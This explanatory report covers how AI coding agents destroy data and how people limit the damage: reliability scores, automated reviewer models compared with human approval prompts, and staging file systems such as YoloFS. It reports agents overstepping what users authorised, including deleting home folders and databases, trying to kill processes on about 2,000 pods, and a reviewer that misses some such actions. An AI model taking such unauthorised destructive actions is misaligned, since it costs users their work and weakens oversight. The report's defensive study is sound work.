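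This fault reduced the average pass rate of 16 models from 69.5% to 56.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all had pass rates of about 92% without the fault, as in an ordinary test, but fell to 79.1%, 88.2% and 76.7% with it. The scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra barely changed, so the best models seem to have learned to deal with this fault. Ordinary tests also don't measure the effect of rewording a request. Rabanser and colleagues found that several models coped better with broken tools than with a rephrased instruction.

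Most of these figures count unfinished tasks, many of which do no harm, so they are better evidence that averages hide variation than of how often agents destroy data.

### Frequent small errors and rare total ones

Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. When the first fails, it misnames folders or misplaces files. The second has permanently deleted shared documents twice and once overwrote a settings file that took engineers hours to rebuild. The second agent is clearly worse, even though their success rates are the same.

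The usual way to take severity into account is to multiply it by probability:

expected loss per action = chance of an error × time lost to the error

An agent that makes a mistake once in 100 actions, each taking six minutes to repair, has the same expected loss as an agent that destroys 1,000 hours of work once in a million actions: 3.6 seconds per action. Over 10,000 actions, the first agent's user spends close to ten hours on about 100 small repairs. The second agent's user has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 hours of work.

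A company with a million users might reasonably regard these agents as equally harmful. A single user who couldn't cope with losing 1,000 hours should prefer the first. But people who judge by experience will lean towards the second, because 99 out of 100 of its users will have had no trouble. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common in agents, where most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Until a catastrophe has happened, past losses are therefore a poor basis for predicting future ones.

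Scores that combine frequency and severity can hide the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues give violations of an agent's rules a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. An agent with a minor violation in 4% of its tasks therefore gets the same safety score as one with a severe violation in 1%, since 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 × 1. Losing a company's only database is much more than four times as bad as a minor slip. The researchers do keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't make up for rare disasters.

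### What the theorems on model error prove

Better training can reduce p. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a narrower theorem than its title suggests, though people who argue that mathematics forbids reducing p to zero often cite it.

It concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch, which nobody can work out from general rules. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often things occur, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain. Under these and some technical assumptions, even if the training data contain no errors,

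rate of false statements ≥ share of facts that appear only once in training − miscalibration − small terms

The number of facts that appear only once in the data is a good indicator of how many are missing. If half the lunches in the data appear only once, about half the lunches in new text will be ones the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to give these unseen lunches about the right total probability. But it can't tell which of them are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

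*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. More generally, the paper proves that when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given answer is valid.

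Kalai and Vempala leave systematic facts, which follow from rules, out of their theorem and state that there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. The more general theorem does apply to them, but it makes errors unavoidable only for a model that can't tell valid answers from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which one DeepSeek model kept getting wrong and a later one, trained to reason step by step, got right. The way a shell replaces `$HOME` also follows rules, so a model that has learned them well enough need not make the mistake that deleted users' home folders. Which of PocketOS's volumes held the live database was an arbitrary fact that the model could not have learned from public text, though the agent could have looked it up.

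*Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound for arbitrary facts becomes vacuous if one of the technical assumptions is dropped and the training data are large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

The main reply to the claim of inevitability comes from the theorems' own inventors. Kalai and colleagues write that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program with a list of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. It would not be calibrated in the required sense, but later training often makes models less calibrated anyway. They blame the persistence of errors largely on tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so that guessing always pays. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty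 of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. For a model whose chance of being right is c,

expected score from answering = c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t.

An agent can stop and ask, which is its equivalent of saying "I don't know." If a wrong deletion does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should delete only when it is more than 99.9% confident that the deletion is right.

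This works only if the model can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked models for their confidence after each task. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better than older ones, but on GAIA, a test with open-ended research tasks, they were not noticeably better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Models also seldom stop on their own. Wan and colleagues gave models one tool for asking a question and another for reporting that they were stuck. On the tasks that no model ever passed, the models used these tools in only eight of 1,710 attempts. In nearly all the other attempts, they submitted a wrong answer.

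### Why no checker can judge every program

If the model can't be certain, another program could check each command before it runs, but no checker can correctly predict what every possible program will do. This limit matters because agents also write and run whole programs, such as the script that emptied Craig's mirror. Simple commands are easy to check, since anyone who knows what `old` is can see what `rm -rf old` deletes.

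The proof is short. Imagine a checker that takes any program and always answers correctly whether it will delete the home folder. Then somebody could write this program, which runs the checker on its own code:

```
if check(my_own_code) == "deletes the home folder":
    stop
else:
    delete the home folder
```

If the checker's answer is that the program deletes the folder, the program stops without deleting anything. If the answer is that the folder is safe, the program deletes it. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

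In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it does has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state the machine might be in, but even one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

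Rice's theorem leaves plenty of room for useful checks. It rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but a checker may also answer "can't tell" and send those programs to a person. Programmers can also write programs that are easy to prove safe. Here is a safer version of the script for the mirror:

```
for each path in the list:
    if real_location(path) is inside the mirror:
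        delete the file at path
    else:
        stop
```

Before the loop starts, the script has deleted nothing outside the mirror. Each pass through the loop either deletes a file inside the mirror or stops. So the script never deletes a file outside the mirror, however long the list is and whatever a model put in it. This is a complete proof of that one property, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

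The proof holds only if `real_location` follows junctions correctly and no other program replaces a folder with a link between the check and the deletion.

A sandbox removes the need to predict whether a program will try to write outside the project folder, because the operating system checks each write when the program attempts it and blocks any outside the folder. Rice's theorem is therefore no obstacle. The sandbox can still have bugs, but its makers have to get one set of rules right instead of analysing every program an agent might write.

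### When the request has more than one meaning

Even a perfect proof covers only the property that somebody stated. The script above never deletes anything outside the mirror, as its author proved, but it would still delete a user's only notes about the tests if they were saved inside the mirror.

Some of this uncertainty comes from the request itself. Suppose that 90% of the people who write "clean up Downloads" want to keep most of what is there, and 10% want the folder emptied. The agent receives the same words from both groups. If it has no other information and must choose one of these outcomes, it will be wrong for at least 10% of these people, however capable the model is. It can do better only by getting more information, for example by asking the user.

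Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves this out. They give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their analysis counts the answer as valid because nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

Test scores mostly leave out ambiguous instructions as well, because a test needs one correct result. For *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times, looked at those with low success rates and rewrote the instructions until they thought only one outcome was possible. Few users test their requests this way before giving them to an agent. Rabanser and colleagues still reported errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including some ambiguous instructions, and left those tasks out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives ambiguity, chance and changes of plan as possible reasons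 why an agent succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next.

### Limiting the loss instead of the risk

A user shouldn't rely on p alone, because it is hard to measure, varies between situations and depends partly on what the user meant. That doesn't make agents too dangerous to use, since doctors, pilots and system administrators can't guarantee their next action either.

The size of the loss is easier to control:

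largest loss from one action ≤ everything the action can change − everything the user can restore

The agent in the earlier example destroys 1,000 hours of work once in a million actions, an expected loss of 3.6 seconds per action. If the user makes a copy every night that the agent can't reach, and notices any loss the same day, an accident destroys at most a day's work, say eight hours. The expected loss per action falls to about 0.03 seconds, although the model is just as likely to make the mistake. If the true rate turns out to be 1 in 1,000, the user will have far more accidents than expected, but each will still destroy no more than eight hours of work.

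How much a backup copy and a sandbox limit the damage depends on how good they are. Some actions, such as sending an email or revealing a password, can't be reversed from any copy. The user can limit the damage from these only by preventing the agent from taking them without permission.

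## Whether people or automated reviewers catch dangerous commands

Either a person answering an approval prompt or a second model can approve an agent's command. Claude Code originally asked the user by default before every file edit and shell command. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in which a second model, instead of the user, decides whether to approve actions. New sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in this mode since 14 August, and newer versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan.

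Anthropic made the change because it thinks people stop reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. The problem is older than AI agents, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2012 in which few users paid attention to the permission screens shown when they install software. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

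### What the reviewing model checks

The agent can read files and edit most files in the project folder without review. As Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users can inspect those edits afterwards through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer.

The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards refusal. If it would refuse, it rereads the same text and reasons in writing before it decides. It mainly sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's remarks, because a persuasive but wrong justification might sway the reviewer, and the output of tools, because a file or web page might contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent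 found it in a list or made it up.

The reviewer has to decide whether the user authorised the particular action, which is a stricter test than whether it serves the user's goal. According to Anthropic's settings guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, which can overwrite the history of a project's shared copy, but "force-push this branch" does. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in Git. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

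Several of the default rules would apply to accidents like those at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. Anthropic's current documentation lists `terraform destroy` among the commands the reviewer blocks, along with irreversible deletion of files that existed before the session. Another rule covers stored resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name, such as PocketOS's volume.

The harness has a separate check for commands that would delete a home folder. When it detects one, it normally prompts the user in the terminal and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands and recommends using a sandbox as well.

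### What happens after a refusal

When the reviewer refuses an action, the harness does not run it. The agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user.

A user can approve the action in a message, but the message has to be specific. "You can force-push" is not enough without the branch name. Users can also tell the agent "don't push", and the reviewer will enforce this unless the message is lost when the conversation is summarized. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

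In one long session at Anthropic, an AI agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running containers). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

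The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer stopped it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
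| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed. They stopped 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it refused (15%). Using both people and the reviewer would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, but pointed out that the reviewer still let 11% of the commands through.

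The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the most likely explanation. But people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, some of the drop may have come from testing more fast clickers later on.

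### How far the experiment resembles real use

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the testers' figure is only about two percentage points. But the testers may not have behaved as people do on their own computers. They worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully. A developer protecting the only copy of a project would probably stop more than 13.6%, but would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the reviewer.

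The commands were clearly dangerous, which may also have made them easier for the reviewer to catch. Many accidents in real use began with a command that looked like a sensible next step. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without stopping to ask.

The 97% approval rate among real users doesn't prove that they are careless, because someone who reads every command carefully would also approve 97% if that share were harmless. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39% of proposed plans that users reject before the agent starts work, which suggests that people do read plans. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

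Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are a useful addition to the experiment because the users did have something to lose. But the users chose their own mode, and they may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which alone could make the rate higher under manual approval.

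People were much more alert in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In that study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven.

Several things made Yan's task easier. There were only 18 prompts, and they used plain descriptions, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Seven of the 18 were out of scope, so participants had little chance to get used to approving everything. They also had no other work to do. But a user might welcome some of the seven out-of-scope actions. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 12 approved deleting the timesheet.

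In another of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the actions first and referred any it would not approve to the participants. It correctly referred all seven out-of-scope actions, but the participants then approved 46% of them. A reviewer that refers every doubtful action to a person therefore can't stop the harmful ones that person approves. Claude Code's reviewer usually refuses the action itself, which avoids this problem but can also block actions the user wanted.

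### Nine misses among 52 actions

Anthropic had published less favorable figures in March. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, the reviewer wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

Fifty-two is a small sample. To see which true miss rates fit the result, let p be the true rate and keep every value for which the observed 9/52 is within 1.96 standard errors:

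|9/52 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/52)

The reviewer might miss about 9% to 30% of such actions (95% range). Anthropic found the 52 actions because an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, so the sample also leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project) as permission for a force push. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result because the workload was different.

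Anthropic could make the reviewer stricter. The quick first decision on its own missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but refused 8.5% of the harmless ones, or 850 wrong refusals per 10,000 harmless actions instead of 40.

Even at 0.4%, most refusals may be mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. The reviewer stops about eight of them and wrongly refuses about 40 of the other 9,990, so five out of six refusals are wrong. A person who saw that many false alarms would soon start ignoring them, whereas an agent normally just tries another approach. Occasionally a wrong refusal does real damage, as when an automated check kept the agent at the Mythic Society from stopping its own deletion. (The reports do not identify that check as auto mode.)

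### When the command does not show its effect

People and models can't always tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild the program. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes, which could be a folder of replaceable files or the source code and its Git history.

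Of the 290 reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 31 involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information. In one case, the user was asked to approve `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever the script contains. The user could not have determined its effect from the command alone.

Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Anthropic's harness now runs `git status` and shows the reviewer whether there are changes that Git has not stored. This would help protect a user's half-finished edits, but probably not the junctions in Craig's mirror, which did not appear in the command.

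Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode on 682 tasks, which included planted instructions as well as ordinary mistakes. With auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any approval. The reviewer in this test ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so the result is weak evidence about the product Anthropic's customers use.

### When a human question is still worth asking

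Asking the user helps less if they may not catch the mistake. In the earlier example of a risky folder deletion, asking saved 24 minutes on average because the user always caught the mistake. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, the average saving falls to about three minutes, and at the 5% rate after many prompts, it falls to just over one minute.

A system that asks a reviewer about everything can be less safe than one that asks rarely, because the reviewer tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model and does not test it on people. Its example compares a system that asks five questions a day with one that asks 500.

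The best reason to ask the user is that they know something the reviewer can't find out. Only the user may know that a folder called `old` contains the sole copy of a thesis, or which of two similarly named databases customers depend on. The question has to prompt the user to apply that knowledge. Nick Davidov was asked before he lost his family photographs, but the question described the files as temporary Office files, so he had no reason to refuse. He would have had one if the prompt had listed the folder's actual contents and shown that the deletion would bypass the Trash. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action.

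Asking users about a whole plan before the work starts also helps, since they seem to read plans more closely than single commands. They can still interrupt later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. For ordinary edits, reviewing the result before accepting it may be easier than answering questions along the way.

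Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. Users can add an "ask" rule to keep being asked for approval of chosen commands, such as deployments. The rule takes effect before the automated reviewer sees the command.

Users can easily add too many of these rules. When Yan let a third group of participants choose between "allow", "ask" and "never" for four kinds of action, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that the assistant asked them about. It is better to choose "never" for actions the user already knows an agent should never take, such as deleting the production database, and keep "ask" for decisions that depend on the circumstances.

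## Holding changes back so that they can be checked and undone

Checking a command's effect is often easier than predicting it. For example, a reviewer has to work out from other files what `make clean` will delete, but anyone can see what is missing after it runs. Waiting for the effect is safe as long as the user can still undo it.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GoEX* that people should supervise agents by checking the results of an action after it runs, which they call "post-facto validation". They call checking the action before it runs "pre-facto validation". They write that tasting a cake is probably a better way to judge it than checking the recipe, but concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process.

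Their program, GoEx, tries to make an agent's actions reversible. With a database, it can keep a group of changes open until the user accepts or rejects them. With files, it can save versions in Git and confine the agent to that repository. It can also have the model write an undo command for each new type of action, and GoEx then records whether the command worked. Patil and colleagues describe this last method as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but a single mistake can still lose 15 years of photographs. For actions with no undo, GoEx limits what the agent can do, for example by letting it read emails but not send them.

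### Three mechanisms in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of file damage, built YoloFS to apply the same idea to everything an agent does to files. A file system is the part of an operating system that organises the files on a disk and carries out requests to read or change them. YoloFS sits between the agent and a Linux computer's ordinary file system. Every program the agent starts has to go through YoloFS, so it handles a deletion the same way whether the request comes from `rm`, a Python script or a compiled program.

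YoloFS stages all changes. The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they had happened, but the real files stay as they were until the user commits the changes, which applies them to the disk. The user can also reject them all. The agent cannot commit its own changes because YoloFS blocks commit requests from the agent's processes.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent finds damage, it can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else. Going back does not erase the abandoned attempt, so the user can still inspect it and the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake.

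Neither mechanism helps with secrets, because nobody can undo the reading of a password. YoloFS therefore lets the user set a rule for each file or folder: allow, deny, read-only, ask, or ask only before writing. When a command touches a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path and the operation. If nobody answers in time, it refuses the operation. For example, YoloFS might ask the user about reading `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, a private key for logging in to other computers, while an ordinary approval prompt would have shown only the name of a script. The answer can become a permanent rule for any command that touches that path.

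### Six operations on one folder

Zhong and colleagues illustrate staging with a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. An agent replaces the contents of `x`, deletes `y`, renames `x` to `y`, and moves the folder into a new one. YoloFS puts new contents in numbered "held" files and keeps a list of the paths where the agent's view differs from the disk. In the table, an arrow shows where YoloFS looks when the agent opens a path.

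| Operation | Held changes afterwards | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty `a/x` | `a/x` → held file 1, empty | `a/x`, `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 2. Write new text to `a/x` | `a/x` → held file 1, with the new text | `a/x`, `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 3. Delete `a/y` | As before, and `a/y` → nothing | `a/x`, `a/z` |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` → held file 1; `a/x` → nothing | `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 5. Create folder `c` | As before, and `c` → held folder 2, empty | `a/y`, `a/z`, `c` |
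| 6. Move `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` → the real `a`, but without `x` and with held file 1 as `y`; `a` → nothing | `c/b/y`, `c/b/z` |

`a/x`, `a/y` and `a/z` stay unchanged on the disk throughout all six steps. When the agent opens `c/b/z` at the end, YoloFS reads the real `a/z`. It never copied that file, so moving the folder would have been just as quick if `z` had been a 40 GB video.

In the review, the user sees the net result: `a` has become `c/b`, `x` is gone and `y` has changed. If the user rejects this, YoloFS discards the held files and the list. If the user commits, YoloFS makes the changes on the disk, and the original text of `x` and `y` is lost unless there is a copy elsewhere.

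If each step had been a separate command, the agent could have undone the deletion of `y`. YoloFS logs every change to the list, so it could replay the log up to the snapshot after step 2 and restore the view in which `a/y` still existed. If the agent then wrote to `a/x` again, YoloFS would put the text in a new held file, because the earlier snapshot still uses held file 1.

### What Git, disk snapshots and OverlayFS miss

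Git can show and reverse changes only to files that it tracks inside one repository, not to ignored files or the rest of the home folder. The agent can also destroy the Git history, as happened when the script that emptied Craig's mirror deleted `.git/objects`. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, agents routinely destroy work the user has not yet saved in Git by running Git commands such as `git reset --hard`. YoloFS treats `.git` as an ordinary folder and holds back changes to it too.

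The ZFS and Btrfs file systems can take a snapshot of a large area of a disk. Their snapshots cover files that Git ignores, but don't separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. If the user writes three pages while the agent is working, restoring a snapshot taken before the agent started removes those pages along with the damage. The user could copy back individual files instead, but would need to know which ones the agent had changed. Users of other file systems would also have to move their data before they could use either one.

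OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, comes closest to staging. It places a writable layer over a read-only folder, and all changes go into that layer. However, renaming a file copies its whole contents, so renaming the 40 GB video would write another 40 GB. The layer also records only the combined result of all commands, so undoing a single command requires a separate layer for each one. In Zhong and colleagues' test, OverlayFS failed at about 50 layers.

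Agent developers have often used makeshift ways of holding changes back. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) lists temporary folders, copies of containers and `git stash`, which sets unfinished changes aside. The paper presents BranchFS, a research file system that also stages changes and takes snapshots. Like OverlayFS, it stacks layers, and finding a file takes longer as they accumulate. YoloFS keeps only the current list in use and leaves past states in the log, so old snapshots do not slow it down.

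### Hidden damage in eleven small projects

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice damage by preparing 11 small projects in which a routine command also did something destructive. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. In some projects, the agent could have discovered the destructive behavior by reading one script, but in three, the command was a compiled program with no source code available.

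Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. In the eleventh, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored an earlier snapshot in eight projects, although the researchers had not told it to look for destructive changes. After running one of the compiled programs, which was supposed to check code for likely mistakes, Claude saw that two files were missing, reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool, and restored them.

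In the remaining three projects, Claude saw and accepted the changes. A deployment script had copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which Claude took to be normal for a deployment. An installation script had replaced the user's settings with defaults, and another program had reset two settings files while supposedly fixing them. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes.

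The design provides that protection whether or not the agent notices a problem. The eight corrections are more informative, but they come from only 11 tasks, and that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 39% and 94%. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, because the researchers wanted unexpected effects to be easier to detect. In a large project, where a build may change thousands of files, the agent could more easily overlook a missing file.

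The other agents did little better without YoloFS. Codex asked permission to leave its sandbox in all 11 projects, but its prompts showed only the command, not the damage it would do. Zhong and colleagues therefore did not count these requests as successes, which is fair because people in Anthropic's experiment seldom stopped even clearly dangerous commands.

### Routine work and speed

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether YoloFS interfered with ordinary work, using 112 tasks. Each task involved one operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside the project, outside it or through a link. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without. YoloFS reduced the average number of questions per task from 0.9 to 0.4, mainly because it doesn't prompt for changes inside the project.

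Codex also averaged 0.4 questions and completed every task, by relying on its sandbox. YoloFS did not ask fewer questions than Codex, so its advantage is that the user can undo changes inside the project. The comparison was made before Claude Code switched to automatic review, which reduces the number of questions without staging anything. The test program always chose "allow", so the results do not show whether people would answer YoloFS's questions more carefully than other prompts.

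YoloFS was nearly as fast as Ext4, an ordinary Linux file system. It read and wrote a 1 GB file at speeds within 2% of Ext4's, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower and BranchFS up to 93% slower. In a longer test, the researchers built the Linux kernel, applied a series of changes and rebuilt it after each one. YoloFS took about as long as Ext4, apart from 3.5 extra seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

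The 1 GB file was already a held file when the test began. YoloFS copies a real file the first time an agent opens it for writing, so changing one line of a 40 GB file would take much longer. The held copies also take up disk space. If ten commands each change the same 1 GB file, the snapshots could need about 10 GB.

### Effects outside the file system

YoloFS would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent's web request did not change any files on the computer where the agent was running. YoloFS might have asked the user for permission before the agent read the file containing the token, but only if that file was outside the project or the user had marked it as sensitive. Rejecting the session's changes later does not make a token secret again once the user has allowed a program to read it.

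Other researchers have tried to hold back actions on remote services. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The agent can cancel the bookings, perhaps for a fee, but it can't unsend the email. The *Atomix* system makes the bookings immediately and holds the email until all of them have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and the car and discards the email. In a test, it sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

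This works only if somebody has correctly labelled the action as irreversible and the agent has no other way to perform it. A `curl` command typed into an unrestricted shell would bypass the system. Holding an action back is also impractical when the agent needs the service's response for its next step. Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting volumes doesn't depend on labels or on how the agent sends the request, because the service itself holds the deletion back.

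*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deals with steps that look harmless one at a time but can do harm in combination. For example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log containing a password-like key, summarises the log, and prepares to post the summary to a team's chat. Cordon keeps the message in an outbox until it has checked where the contents came from. In 45 workflows known to be risky, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14.

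Such systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### When the user accepts a bad change

Staging delays the user's decision until there is better evidence, but the user can still decide wrongly. Alexey Grigorev saw `terraform destroy` and let it run. A list of the resources it would delete might have stopped him, but people can skim lists, especially at the end of a long session with hundreds of changed files. Zhong and colleagues did not test how well people review staged changes.

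The list makes deletions much easier to spot than wrong contents. If an agent miscopies a price while sorting a ledger, the review shows that the ledger has changed, as the user expected. The error may be tedious to find if the sorting has also moved most of the entries.

The user may also keep editing the real files while the agent works on its own view of them. If both change `report.py` and the user then commits, YoloFS replaces the real file with the agent's version, which could overwrite the user's edits. Zhong and colleagues leave merging work from different sessions to other tools. After a commit, recovery again depends on a separate backup.

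### What users can set up today

Anyone can download YoloFS, but it runs only on Linux, where it supports the default kernels of Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04. It works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini. It is a research system that handles every file operation the agent makes, so it is sensible to try it first on a computer with good backups.

Claude Code has built-in restore points. The command `/rewind` returns files to their state before an earlier request, and the saved copies last about 30 days by default. Rewinding can miss changes made by shell commands, and Anthropic warns that it also skips symbolic and hard links and usually does not undo edits by sub-agents. Someone who delegates most editing to sub-agents would therefore need Git as well.

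A Linux program called jai protects the rest of the home folder when the user starts an agent by typing `jai claude` in a project folder. The agent can change the project folder directly, but jai saves its changes to anything else in the home folder separately and leaves the originals alone. According to Stanford's *Security Model*, a stray `rm -rf ~` would destroy the project but not the other files. In this default mode, the agent can still read most of the user's files and use the network. With the option `-D`, jai also holds back changes to a project in the home folder. Stanford's *jai*, the program's manual, also shows how to make `.git` read-only. To keep any held changes, the user has to move them back by hand.

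AgentFS, from the database company Turso, holds back changes to the project folder itself. Turso adds a sandbox because the held layer alone would not stop the agent from writing elsewhere. Turso gives commands for starting Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode this way. For the request to clean up a folder, the user could type:

```
cd ~/Downloads
agentfs run --session tidy claude
agentfs diff tidy
```

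The second line starts the agent, and the third line lists what it changed. As Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* explains, AgentFS records a deletion as a marker that hides the file from the agent and leaves the original in place. If the list shows that the agent deleted `old`, the thesis is still in the real folder. The user then applies the wanted changes by hand or with a script, or deletes the session to discard them all.
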